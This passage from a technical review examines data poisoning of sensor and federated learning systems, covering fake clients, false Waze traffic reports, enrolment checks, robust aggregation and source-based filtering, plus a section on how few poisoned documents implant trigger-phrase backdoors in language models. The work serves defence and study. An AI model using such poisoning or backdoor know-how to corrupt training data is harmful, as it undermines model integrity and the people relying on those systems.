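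$$-\frac{\varphi(z_f)}{1 - f}\,\sigma,$$

where *f* is the number of fake clients divided by the number of honest ones, *z_f* is the point that a share *f* of the honest values exceed, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. This comes to about −0.20σ for 100 fake clients and −0.42σ for 250. The error in one round is small, but the fake clients pull towards the same bad model every time, so the errors add up. Random noise points in a new direction each round, and Cao and Gong suspect that its effects cancel out.

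Clipping helped only partly. On a set of clothing images, the model was 85% accurate without an attack and 68% accurate under attack with trimming and the best clipping bound. A tighter bound stopped more of the attack but also shrank the legitimate updates.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, applied a similar attack to a model that forecasts mobile data traffic, using records from 100 base stations in Milan. As in MPAF, each fake station pulls the shared model towards a bad one. It multiplies the difference between the two models by a factor that starts at 10 instead of a million, because, they argue, a server could easily spot million-fold updates.

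When the server used the median, the average forecasting error was 0.211 without an attack. It rose to 0.229 with 5% fake stations, 0.258 with 10%, and 100 with 20%, the highest value the team recorded. With 20% fake stations, the team's own defence, which discards extreme values of each parameter, had an error of 72.4, more than 300 times the normal error. The team describes it as more effective than the alternatives, but the forecasts would be useless with either method.

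The size of the updates cannot explain all of this, because a median depends on which side of the middle a value lies, not on how far away it is. Yet the team's version of MPAF, with its larger factor, barely affected the median at 20%, perhaps because it pulled towards a different model.

Both experiments also assume that the server accepts the fake clients. That is realistic for an app anyone can install, but a mobile operator knows which base stations it has built. Zhang and colleagues explain how cheaply an attacker could imitate a station, but not how the imitation would get past the operator's enrolment.

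### Checking who joins

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, measured the effect of an enrolment check. They divided real patient records among ten simulated hospitals, which together trained a model to predict deaths in hospital. From the tenth round, fake hospitals joined and trained on real records with flipped labels. In the protected version, an authority gave each genuine hospital a signed credential, and the server ignored updates from anyone without one.

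The table shows the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Defence | 5 fake hospitals (33%) | 10 fake hospitals (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Clipping | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
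| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Enrolment check, then averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

The robust rules worked while the fake hospitals were a minority and failed when they made up half. FoolsGold gives little weight to clients whose updates are too similar, so it caught fake hospitals that all pursued the same goal. In another test, the fake hospitals sent random updates and added different noise to each. Their updates were then less alike than those of the honest hospitals, and FoolsGold gradually shifted all the weight to the fake ones. Five fake hospitals were enough to reduce the AUC to 0.464.

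The enrolment check rejected every fake hospital, whatever it sent. It also applied a freshness check to identity, rejecting old credentials that someone sent again after the authority had revoked them. It did not protect against genuine hospitals that turned dishonest. When the two largest flipped their own labels, the average AUC was 0.411. Adding the median after the enrolment check raised it to 0.893, because the median can handle a dishonest minority, in this case two hospitals out of ten.

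Tertulino and colleagues recorded only a hash of each update on a blockchain they ran on their own computer. They estimate that this would cost about US$28 a round on the main Ethereum network, or US$0.14 plus data fees on a cheaper one. If the hospitals already trust the aggregator, it could check their credentials itself and avoid this expense.

Hospitals are few, and licensing authorities already know them. For consumer wearables, the closest equivalent is hardware-backed identity, in which the service allows one account for each private key held in a device's secure component. Each fake identity then costs as much as a device. At US$200 a watch, outvoting the example fleet would cost about US$20,000, and outvoting a million users US$200 million. Causing a targeted error may take far fewer identities. The key also proves only that the watch is real, so an attacker could buy ten watches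 and shake them to produce false motion data.

A cheaper measure is to limit how many new clients can join in each round, which *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists among existing countermeasures. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 21 rounds to place 101 fake wearables in the example fleet. This gives the operator time to notice the attack, but the fake clients also take places from honest people who want to join.

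### False reports from the public

Some services depend on large numbers of volunteers, so they cannot restrict enrolment much. The web is similarly open, so strangers can plant documents there that later end up in the training data of language models.

In a well-documented case, researchers Wang and colleagues injected false traffic data into Waze, a live service. They chose empty roads, worked at night and stopped if real users came near. On a highway in Texas, they had 1,000 virtual cars drive in a loop at 15 miles per hour for an hour. Waze showed a traffic jam after five minutes and kept it on the map for the rest of the hour. Where no real users were nearby, one slow virtual car was enough to create a false jam. Waze also rerouted drivers when a false jam made their original route look slower.

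To find out how fake cars compete with real ones, the team mixed slow and fast virtual cars and worked out how Waze combined their speeds. Their formula is

$$S = \frac{S_{\text{maj}}\, N_{\text{maj}} + S_{\text{avg}}\, N_{\text{min}}}{N_{\text{maj}} + N_{\text{min}}},$$

where *N*maj and *N*min are the sizes of the larger and smaller groups, *S*maj is the larger group's speed, and *S*avg is the ordinary average of all the cars. Take two real cars at 65 miles per hour and three fake ones at 25. Their average speed is 41, just above the 40 at which Waze showed a jam on a highway. The formula gives 31.4, so a jam appears. With three real cars and two fake ones, it gives 58.6. Extra weight for the majority protects the map from a few odd readings, but it helps an attacker who can create the majority.

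The attack changed the live map and the routes that Waze calculated from it. Wang and colleagues did not report any effect on a trained model, so this was not data poisoning in the strict sense. A false jam disappeared by itself within half an hour if no other cars came, and within two to five minutes once the measured speed returned to normal.

Data in a training archive has no such expiry time. Digital Trends' *Google’s Waze app is being misused by speeding drivers* mentions that the Volpe Center, a US transport research centre, uses Waze data to predict crashes. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) notes that transport models rely on journeys shared by users, any of whom could send false ones. A false jam that lasted an hour on the map could remain in a prediction model's data for years, but the Waze experiments did not test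 this.

Pollution monitoring has the same weakness, though there is less evidence of attacks. The systems that Marche and colleagues reviewed collect readings from sensors on buses, shared bicycles and phones, and some use the readings to train models that forecast air quality. Only three of the reviewed works discuss security, and methods for scoring contributors' reliability are largely absent. Marche and colleagues list data poisoning as a risk but report no measured attack. False readings could be hard to notice because cheap sensors drift over time and react to humidity and to gases they are not meant to measure.

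### Defences that leave a system open

Simple account checks stop careless attackers. All 1,000 virtual cars in Texas used one internet address, which Waze could have blocked. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker could instead route the traffic through a mobile network and pass text-message checks with disposable phone numbers. Strict limits on reports per account force the attacker to run more accounts, so these limits work best when accounts are expensive.

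Reputation systems give more weight to contributors whose past reports turned out to be right. Without a trusted measurement, it is hard to tell which reports were right. One approach, truth discovery, estimates the true value as a weighted average, raises the weight of contributors close to that estimate, and repeats. Suppose three honest sensors on a street report a pollution level of 40 and five fake ones report 10. The first average is 21.25, which is closer to the fake readings. If each weight is one divided by the distance from the estimate, the next estimate is 17.9, and the honest sensors lose more influence with each repetition. *RDPP-TD* (2025), a reputation scheme for mobile sensing, includes colluding contributors of this kind in its threat model.

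An attacker can also build a good reputation with true reports before starting to lie. If newcomers' reports get full weight, someone with a bad record can open a new account, but if they get almost none, honest volunteers have little influence at first and may lose interest. Marche and colleagues already see a lack of incentives as a reason volunteers abandon these projects.

Comparing nearby sensors makes a lone false reading stand out, but an attacker only has to outnumber the honest sensors in one place. This is easiest where honest sensors are few, which is also where crowdsourced monitoring is most useful. An official reference station is much harder to override, but most neighbourhoods do not have one. Discarding all reports that contradict each other is also risky, because an attacker could then send false reports to get real ones discarded.

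Wang and colleagues proposed a check that needs no special hardware. When two phones appear to be close together, the service has one broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi and the other report the code it receives. On a highway, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart. Each success links two accounts in a network of meetings. An attacker can fake meetings between virtual cars, but can link them to real drivers only through phones that the attacker physically carries. The service starts from a few trusted places, such as known public Wi-Fi points, and follows short random paths through the network. These paths rarely reach the fake accounts, so the service can rank those accounts as suspicious.

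In a simulation with 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones, the method ranked a fake account as more suspicious than a real one over 98% of the time when the attacker carried one phone. The attacker needed about 500 phones to make the ranking no better than chance. Real meeting patterns may differ from the simulated ones, and an honest driver in a remote area who rarely meets anyone could look like a fake.

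The check also reveals to the service who has met whom, which some volunteers will not accept. Protecting their privacy can make false data harder to find. With local differential privacy, each phone randomly alters its data before sending them, so the service learns about the crowd but little about any individual. A strange route may then come from an attacker or from this random noise. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Trajectory Data* (2025) describes an attack on travel records collected this way, against which simple defences proved ineffective.

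The operator of an open service could show a new report immediately but keep it out of the training set until a trusted sensor or an established contributor has confirmed it. A report of a traffic jam has to appear on the map within minutes to be useful, but it can be added to the training set later.

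## How the entry point changes the damage

An attacker who reaches more of the training data does not always do more harm. Ten fake wearables can damage the example fleet's fall detector more than a corrupt edge node that labels two and a half times as many records, because the attacker can choose what the fake wearables send.

### Reach and effect in the example fleet

One hijacked wearable supplies 1,000 of the fleet's 100,000 records, or 1%. One edge node labels 25% of the records. Ten fake wearables that send 1,000 records each supply 9.1% of the training set, which grows to 110,000 records. A Trojan in a component reaches every wearable that contains it, possibly all of them, and a data engineer with write access to the cloud database can alter every record.

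The effect of these shares depends on whether the attacker controls labels or readings. For an attacker who labels a share *r* of all falls "no fall", the formula 1/(2(1 − *r*)) from the section on edge labelers gives the detector's new alarm threshold. That formula does not apply to an attacker who can alter only measurements. A rough guide in that case is the shift of an average. If a share ε of the records has readings displaced by an amount *d*, the average reading moves by

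$$\Delta = \varepsilon d.$$

The table shows the results of both calculations for the fleet, assuming the attacker either hides every fall they can reach or adds 1 g, the acceleration of gravity, to every reading they can reach.

| Attacker | Records within reach | Alarm threshold (normally 0.5) | Shift of the average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wearable that labels its own data | 1% | 0.505 | 0.01 g |
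| Ten fake wearables that label their own data | 9.1% | 0.55 | 0.09 g |
| One edge labeler | 25% | 0.667 | None, as it cannot alter readings |
| Trojan in every accelerometer | 100% | Not applicable, as it cannot set labels | 1 g |
| Cloud insider | 100% | No alarms at all | 1 g |

The Trojan causes a shift of at most 1 g, or 0.01 g if the attacker can trigger only one device. A constant error in every device may do no harm.

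The change in a dataset's average is a good guide to the damage from poisoning only for models that rely on averages. For example, a simple detector might put its cut-off halfway between the average peak of a fall and the average peak of an everyday movement. If one wearable adds 1 g to its falls, the cut-off moves by 0.005 g, far less than the difference between two wearers. A neural network, however, can learn the altered records as a separate pattern, which is how a backdoor works.

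The 0.55 for the fake wearables assumes that they send an ordinary mix of movements, of which a tenth are falls. They could do much more damage by sending nothing but imitation falls with the label "no fall". The genuine data contain 10,000 falls, so the ten fake wearables would add one false "no fall" for each of them. Among windows that show a real fall with probability *p*, the share with the label "fall" would drop from *p* to

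$$\frac{p}{1 + p},$$

which is never more than one half. The detector would therefore never raise an alarm. With *c* imitation falls for each genuine one, the threshold is 1/(2 − *c*). A single hijacked wearable that replaces all its records with imitation falls raises the threshold to 0.527, compared with 0.505 if it only relabels its wearer's real ones. An edge labeler cannot do this, because it can mislabel only the falls that its wearers actually have.

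This attack leaves an obvious trace. About 100 of every 1,000 windows from an honest wearable are fall-like, compared with all 1,000 from a fake one. A cloud trainer could limit the number of fall-like windows it accepts per device, which would force the fake wearables to send a more ordinary mix. The trainer would have to identify these windows from the readings, because they are labeled as containing no falls.

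### Count and share

Hiding falls becomes harder as the fleet grows. With 1,000 wearables and 40 edge nodes, one corrupt node would hide 2.5% of the falls instead of 25%, and the threshold would be 0.513 instead of 0.667. For backdoors, though, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share.

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text per parameter, so larger models received proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These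 documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean data, the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still determined whether the attack worked.

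The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller data set. When Souly and colleagues increased the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000, a given number of poisoned examples succeeded about as often. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more in fine-tuning than the poisoned share of the data, but their more complex backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

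Competition from clean data is a likely reason for the difference between backdoors and hidden falls. Every correctly labelled fall counteracts a false "no fall" label on a similar window. But ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it gives the model no examples that contradict the backdoor.

Anthropic cautions that the experiments used simple, low-stakes backdoors, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that attackers' main obstacle is getting their documents into a training set at all. That obstacle is smaller in the example fleet, where an enrolled wearable's records enter the training set automatically.

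### What carries over to sensor data

The figure of 250 poisoned documents does not apply directly to a sensor model. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas a SmartFall window holds 128 readings of movement, and classifying windows is a different task from generating text. The more general finding, that clean data may not dilute a backdoor, could still apply if genuine readings never contain the trigger. Such a trigger is harder to create in movement data than in text because people knock, shake and drop their wrists in many ways, so a weak vibration may already occur in clean data with correct labels.

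A stronger trigger would stand out more, and Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how strong it has to be. In their model, the data form two bell-shaped clusters, one for each class. The attacker takes a share π of one class, adds a trigger of strength α and gives those records the other class's label. For a linear model, the strength needed for a given success rate grows as

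$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}.$$

For a model that can learn a new feature from the data, as neural networks do, it grows only as

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}.$$

An attacker who cuts the share of poisoned records by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only 3.2 times as strong against the model that learns features. In experiments with networks trained on standard image sets, feature learning also let an attacker use a weaker trigger.

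Suppose one hijacked wearable can plant a backdoor in the 100-device fleet with a vibration of 2 g. If the fleet grows to 10,000 devices, the wearable's share of the fleet falls from 1% to 0.01%. It would then need a vibration of 20 g against a linear model, or 6.3 g against one that learns features. An accelerometer that measures up to 16 g could not record the 20 g vibration. It could record the 6.3 g vibration, but one that strong would be easier to notice.

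Taken literally, this theory also implies that enough clean data will defeat any trigger of fixed strength. Souly and colleagues saw no such effect when the number of clean examples increased a hundredfold, so the theory, which describes a single artificial neuron, is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

In principle a single record can be enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved this for linear models and for a common type of neural network. The attacker does not have to see the training data, but does need to know some general facts about them and about the training method. For a linear classifier, the poisoned record succeeds with high probability if its length *r*, treating the record as a vector, satisfies

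$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \tfrac{4}{C}}\right).$$

Here *n* is the number of clean records, *R* is an upper limit on their length, and *C* is a training setting. The value τ limits how closely any clean record can line up with the attacker's chosen direction. For a large training set, the right-hand side is about *nτR*, so the poisoned record has to grow with the amount of clean data.

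A window of 128 three-axis readings has 384 values, enough that a randomly chosen direction has a better than 90% chance of staying below τ = 0.25 for all 100,000 of the fleet's records. The formula then requires a record about 25,000 times as long as the longest genuine one, which the simplest check on the sensor's range would reject. But this is a worst-case guarantee. In tests on real data, Peinemann and colleagues succeeded with far smaller records, though they did not study whether a defender would notice them.

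Experiments on sensor-like data do not show how many records an attacker needs. *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022) tested backdoors on 13 data sets and limited the trigger to 10% of each signal's range, but poisoned 10% of the training records in every test. In the example fleet, that would mean poisoning every record from ten wearables. Chathoth and Lee misled motion classifiers with small disturbances but did not alter the training data. A weak trigger in movement data therefore looks feasible, but neither experiment held the number of poisoned records fixed while adding clean ones.

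If a few hundred records are enough, an attacker can supply more than that from one wearable, and controlling 25 would add little. The attack then depends on whether the attacker can put the trigger into the readings, attach the wrong label, and produce the trigger again later. A wearable that labels its own data allows all three, whereas an edge labeler gives control of only the labels, and a speaker next to the sensor gives control of only the readings.

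### Corruption in one source or in all of them

Falsifying 1,000 records in the example fleet gives a poison fraction of 1% wherever the attacker enters, but the entry point can change how those records are spread across sources. A hijacked wearable puts them all in one source, while a cloud insider can put ten in every wearable's data, which leaves the cloud trainer no clean source to compare the others with.

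The cloud trainer cannot estimate exactly how many of the fleet's windows show falls if an attacker controls a share β of the records and nobody knows which source each record came from. Jain and Orlitsky (2019) explain why in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*. If the real population has no falls and the attacker invents falls for a share β of the records, the data look the same as honest data in which a share β of the windows show falls. Collecting more data does not help, because the attacker's share stays the same.

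A corrupt wearable is easier to detect when the system knows which wearable sent each record. If 10% of all records are falls, an uncorrupted wearable with 1,000 records will usually report between 8% and 12% falls, so a corrupt one that reports 50% stands out. A corrupt wearable that reports 12% is hard to tell from normal variation, but because it supplies 1% of the data, it raises the overall estimate by only 0.02 percentage points.

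Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume that a share ε of the sources is corrupt and that every source supplies at least *k* records. Honest sources draw their records independently from distributions that differ from the true one by at most η. The corrupt sources can send anything, even after seeing all the honest data. If ε is below 1/900 and there are enough sources, the true distribution can be recovered with an error of at most a constant times

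$$\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The error is the sum of the mistakes in the probabilities of all possible values. Even with unlimited sources and no differences between the honest ones, no method can reliably get the error below ε/√(2*k*).

For one corrupt wearable in the fleet, ε = 0.01 and *k* = 1,000, so this lower limit is

$$\frac{0.01}{\sqrt{2{,}000}} \approx 0.00022.$$

Without information about sources, the corresponding limit is 0.01, about 45 times as high.

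The fleet would not reach 0.00022 in practice. One corrupt wearable in 100 exceeds the theorem's limit of 1/900. Jain and Orlitsky proved a guarantee for a faster method with up to 40% corrupt sources, but its guaranteed error here is 0.068, which is worse than ignoring which source each record came from. The guarantee also needs thousands of sources. In simulations, the method did almost as well as an estimator given the list of corrupt sources, so the guaranteed error is probably far higher than the actual error. Ordinary sampling error would still be about 0.002 with 99,000 uncorrupted records, several times the harm that one well-disguised wearable can do.

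Differences between honest wearers are a bigger obstacle. If η is 0.05 because some wearers fall or move more than others, η alone is more than 200 times the 0.00022. Collecting more records from the same wearers will not remove these differences.

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, extended the approach from estimating a distribution to training a model. Each of *N* sources supplies *m* records. Fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, and all honest records come from the same distribution. Let α be the share of corrupt sources and *k* now the number of honest ones. For common types of model, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the trained model's error exceeds the best possible error by at most

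$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{km}} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

The first term is the normal error from limited clean data, and the second is the error the attack adds. Both shrink as each source supplies more records.

The method compares every pair of sources by looking for the model whose error rates on the two differ most. If even that difference is small, training on one source is about as good as training on the other. The method keeps each source that is close in this sense to at least half of the others, then trains on the combined data from the sources it kept. A corrupt source passes only if its data are similar enough to an honest source's to do little harm. Checking every possible model would be impractical for a large neural network, so the result shows what is possible in principle more than how to build a system.

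Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that a trainer who merges all the records and ignores their sources loses this protection. For some data distributions, an attacker can then push the error above

$$\frac{\alpha}{8(1-\alpha)}$$

with a probability of more than 5%, however many records there are. If a corrupt node controls a quarter of the sources, that is 4.2%. Enlarging the fleet does not solve the problem either, if the share of corrupt sources stays the same. Even the best method can have an error above α/(8*m*), which depends on the number of records per source and not on the number of sources.

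For the example fleet, the requirement that fewer than half of the sources be corrupt matters more than the exact formulas. The requirement holds for one hijacked wearable, ten fake wearables among 110, and an edge node that mislabels data from 25 wearables. It fails for a Trojan active in every accelerometer. It also fails for the insider who changes ten records per wearable, because every source is then corrupt even though the poison fraction is only 1%.

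The comparison requires honest sources to share one distribution, which they don't in any real fleet. It could therefore reject data from honest people with unusual movements, as robust aggregation can. It also works only if each record's source is reliably recorded.

### How long the damage lasts

An online learner updates its model with each new record and then usually discards the record. A cloud trainer can delete a false record from a stored training set, whereas nobody can delete one that an online learner has discarded, though newer data may gradually outweigh its effect.

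How quickly a learner recovers from poisoning depends on how much weight it gives to new data. Suppose it keeps a plain average of everything it has seen, and the average is off after 100,000 records. Halving the error then takes another 100,000 clean records. If each new record instead counts for 1% of the average, halving the error takes only 69 clean records. But such a learner is also easier to poison, because 69 false records would move the average halfway to the attacker's value.

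In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) measured how poisoning affected five online learners, using network traffic from connected devices. In one set of tests, they gave randomly chosen training records wrong labels. They also tested adversarial training, a defence in which the learner trains on extra examples that the defender alters in the same way the attacker does. The table gives each learner's accuracy.

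| Learner | No attack | 40% of labels flipped | No attack, with defence | 40% flipped, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94.2% | 83.9% | 12.3% | 7.6% |
| Streaming Random Patches | 93.6% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 15.3% |
| Leveraging Bagging | 89.8% | 19.1% | 42.9% | 29.6% |

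The two single trees may seem immune to the attack only because they learned very little. Their accuracy and precision match those of a program that always names the more common class, if that class made up 94.2% of the records. The collapse of Leveraging Bagging and Streaming Random Patches is harder to explain. With 40% of labels flipped at random, about 59% of the training labels would still name the more common class, so always choosing it would still give 94.2% accuracy. These learners may have overreacted to short runs of false labels, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

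Without any attack, the defence lowered the accuracy of four of the five learners by 47 to 88 percentage points. With 40% of labels flipped, only Leveraging Bagging did better with the defence than without it. This is probably because, for label flipping, the extra training examples themselves have false labels. That may also explain the best result, 90.6% for Streaming Random Patches when every label was false, because flipping a false label in a two-class task makes it correct again.

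Random noise in the measurements did less harm. When Nwokoye and colleagues altered 40% of the records by up to a tenth of each measurement's range, Leveraging Bagging's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 60.7%, but the other four learners stayed at 89% or above.

The experiments also used drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when a learner's pattern of errors changes. In the label-flipping tests, no alarm coincided with a poisoned record. This is odd because, when every training label was false, any alarm during training would have coincided with a poisoned record. The detectors were probably following different records, such as the test data. If so, the result gives little evidence about whether they can detect poisoning. One detector also raised 13 alarms for the Hoeffding Tree without any attack, so an alarm alone is weak evidence of poisoning.

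Nwokoye and colleagues report no test in which the poisoning stops and clean data follow, so it is unknown whether these learners would recover, or how fast. Souly and colleagues ran such a test on a language model. They planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. A cloud trainer who knows which records are false would do better to delete them and retrain than to wait for clean data to outweigh them.

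### The entry points compared

An attack's visibility depends more on its aim than on its entry point. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared label flipping with backdoors on images of handwritten digits and clothing. The backdoors worked at least 96.7% of the time and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 3.3 percentage points, whereas label flipping caused a visible loss of accuracy. An attacker who can do either may therefore prefer a backdoor, even at an entry point that would allow much broader damage.

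In the table below, M marks an entry based on a measurement, often from a simulation or a related system, and I marks an inference. All reach figures are calculations for the example fleet. There is the least evidence about repair, because most experiments end once the attack has worked.

| Entry point | Reach | Control | Persistence | Visibility | Ease of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End device | 1% per device (I) | Readings (M); labels if the device supplies them (I) | Until someone deletes its records (I) | Low: a poisoned traffic model still recognised all normal traffic (M) | Fairly easy once the device is known (I) |
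| Physical surroundings | 1% per sensor visited (I) | Readings only (M) | The effect can outlast the signal (M) | Low: a poisoned fault detector still passed a healthy machine (M) | Hard, as the device itself passes every check (I) |
| Edge labeler | 25% per node (I) | Labels only, which can be enough for a backdoor (M) | Until someone corrects the labels (I) | High for widespread flips, low for a backdoor (M) | Moderate: the readings are intact but need new labels (I) |
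| Inside access | Up to 100% (I) | Readings, labels and code (I) | Long, especially if the fault is in the code (I) | Low if the insider knows the checks (I) | Hard if the insider has also altered logs and backups (I) |
| Design and manufacture | Up to 100%, or 1% per device triggered from nearby (I) | Readings (M) | As long as the hardware is in use (I) | Low: untriggered sensors read within 3% of clean ones on average (M) | Very hard: someone may have to replace the part (I) |
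| Outside injection | 9.1% for ten fake devices (I) | The attacker's own records and labels (M) | Minutes on a live traffic map (M); years in a training archive (I) | High if fake clients ruin the model's accuracy (M); low for a targeted error (I) | Easy if enrolment records identify the fakes, hard if contributors are anonymous (I) |

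## Tracing poisoned data to its source

If the example fleet's fall detector starts missing falls, the cause could be in any of 100,000 records. A cloud trainer who knows where each record came from can test 100 wearables or four edge nodes instead. This information, called provenance, can include the device, its firmware version, the labeler, the time and every program that changed the data.

Testing whole sources instead of individual records makes the harm easier to measure. Deleting one false record out of 100,000 barely changes a model, but deleting all 1,000 records from a hijacked wearable may change its accuracy enough to notice. Testing sources also takes less computation. Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), an older method that tests records individually, needs at least one training run per record, or at least 100,000 runs here. Testing the wearables takes about 100 runs, and testing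 the edge nodes takes about five.

### Training with and without each source

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, turned this idea into a filter in 2017. The trainer needs reliable provenance and a small set of trusted records, such as windows that people have checked against video. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a feature of the provenance, such as the device, that is likely to separate poisoned records from clean ones.
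2. Group the untrusted records by that feature.
3. Train one model on all the untrusted records and another on all except one group.
4. Test both models on the trusted records. If the model trained without the group does better, remove the group.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other group, using the records that remain.

Suppose four wearables supply data for the detector from the previous section, whose cut-off is halfway between the average peaks of falls and everyday movements. Wearables A, B and C each send two windows of everyday movement, with peaks of 1 g and 2 g, and two of falls, with peaks of 4 g and 5 g. Wearable D belongs to an attacker and sends four windows with peaks of 7 g, all labelled "no fall". These raise the everyday average from 1.5 g to 3.7 g and the cut-off from 3.0 g to 4.1 g.

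The trusted set contains everyday movements of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 2.8 g and falls of 3.5, 4.0, 4.2, 5.0 and 6.0 g.

| Training data | Cut-off | Trusted windows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All four wearables | 4.1 g | 8 of 10 |
| Without A (or B, or C) | 4.4 g | 7 of 10 |
| Without D | 3.0 g | 10 of 10 |

Removing wearable D's data raises the score, so the trainer drops D. Removing any other wearable's data lowers the score, because D's false windows then make up more of what remains. The trainer can also group the data by edge node, which could expose a corrupt labeler, or by supplier, which could expose a bad batch of sensors, and run the same test.

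With real data, removing even a clean group changes the accuracy slightly. A 2018 version of the method, which Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues describe in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, therefore adds a threshold. The trainer takes as many trusted records as one group contains, measures how much they change the model's accuracy, and repeats this with other random selections. If these changes have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the filter removes a group *g* when

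$$A(D \setminus D_g) - A(D) > \mu + \sigma,$$

where *A* is the accuracy on trusted data after training on the records in brackets.

One standard deviation is a low threshold. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of clean groups will exceed it, so the trainer would drop around 16 clean wearables in the example fleet while looking for one hijacked device. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations reduces the expected number of clean wearables dropped to about 0.13, but the filter will miss more poison.

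A single wearable in a large fleet may also have too little influence to measure. For such cases, Baracaldo and colleagues suggest training on 10 to 20 randomly chosen groups, with and without the group under test, and averaging the results of several draws. If 100 wearables supply equal amounts of data, each accounts for 1% of the total, but for about 9% when it is combined with only ten others.

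### Results with trusted data

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the filter on support vector machines, a type of classifier much smaller than a modern neural network. Simulated devices each sent the same number of records, and the compromised ones sent only poisoned records. In the main attack, the attacker flipped labels and moved the measurements closer to the other class. The table gives the models' accuracy in the 2017 tests.

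| Records per device | Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Source filter | Clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 50.1% | 50.6% | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 70 | 20% | 67.6% | 72.8% | 79.2% | 93.0% |
| 70 | 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 59.8% | 92.6% |

The task had two classes, so 50% accuracy is no better than guessing. The filter usually recovered part of the lost accuracy, but models trained with it were still much less accurate than those trained on clean data. With 50 records per device and 10% of devices compromised, the filter did worse than no defence. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that wrongly removing honest devices can do great harm, and this early version of the filter had no calibrated threshold.

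The filter also needs a fairly large trusted set. With ten honest devices, two compromised ones and 200 poisoned records, it needed at least 120 trusted records to do better than no defence. With 280, the result was close to that of clean data. In the 2018 tests, which used the calibrated threshold and 300 trusted records, the filter still improved accuracy when seven of ten devices were compromised.

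A real attacker would probably mix true and false records. If a hijacked wearable falsifies 200 of its 1,000 records, removing its data also removes 800 genuine records, so the gain in accuracy will be smaller and harder to detect.

### Testing without trusted data

If there are no trusted records, the trainer can split each device's records in half, train on one half and test on the other. When checking a device, the trainer also leaves that device's records out of the test, because a compromised device's records would otherwise influence its own result.

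Baracaldo and colleagues used a simulation to show the need to remove a suspect source from the test data as well as the training data. They generated 200 honest records with one measurement, *x*, for which the correct answer was usually "yes" above zero and "no" below. A compromised source added 10 records at *x* = 10 and 20 at *x* = 1, all labelled "no", which moved the model's boundary to 2.84. Removing the source from the training data brought the boundary back to −0.20, but accuracy on the test half fell from 82% to 78% because the model now disagreed with the source's false labels at *x* = 1. When they also removed the source from the test half, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, and the filter identified the source as compromised.

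The filter can still miss a compromised device when another one is also sending false records. In another simulation, device A sent 40 false records at *x* = 5 and device B sent 40 at *x* = 2.5. Removing A lowered the accuracy from 89% to 78% because B's false labels were still in the test, so A appeared to be useful. The filter did catch B, and the trainer could then check A again. However, rechecking every device after each removal could raise the number of training runs in the example fleet from about 100 to about 10,000.

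In tests on handwritten digits, the version without trusted data improved accuracy only when less than 25% of the data was poisoned. In the example fleet, a single edge node would reach that limit if it poisoned all the data it handled.

### Where comparing sources fails

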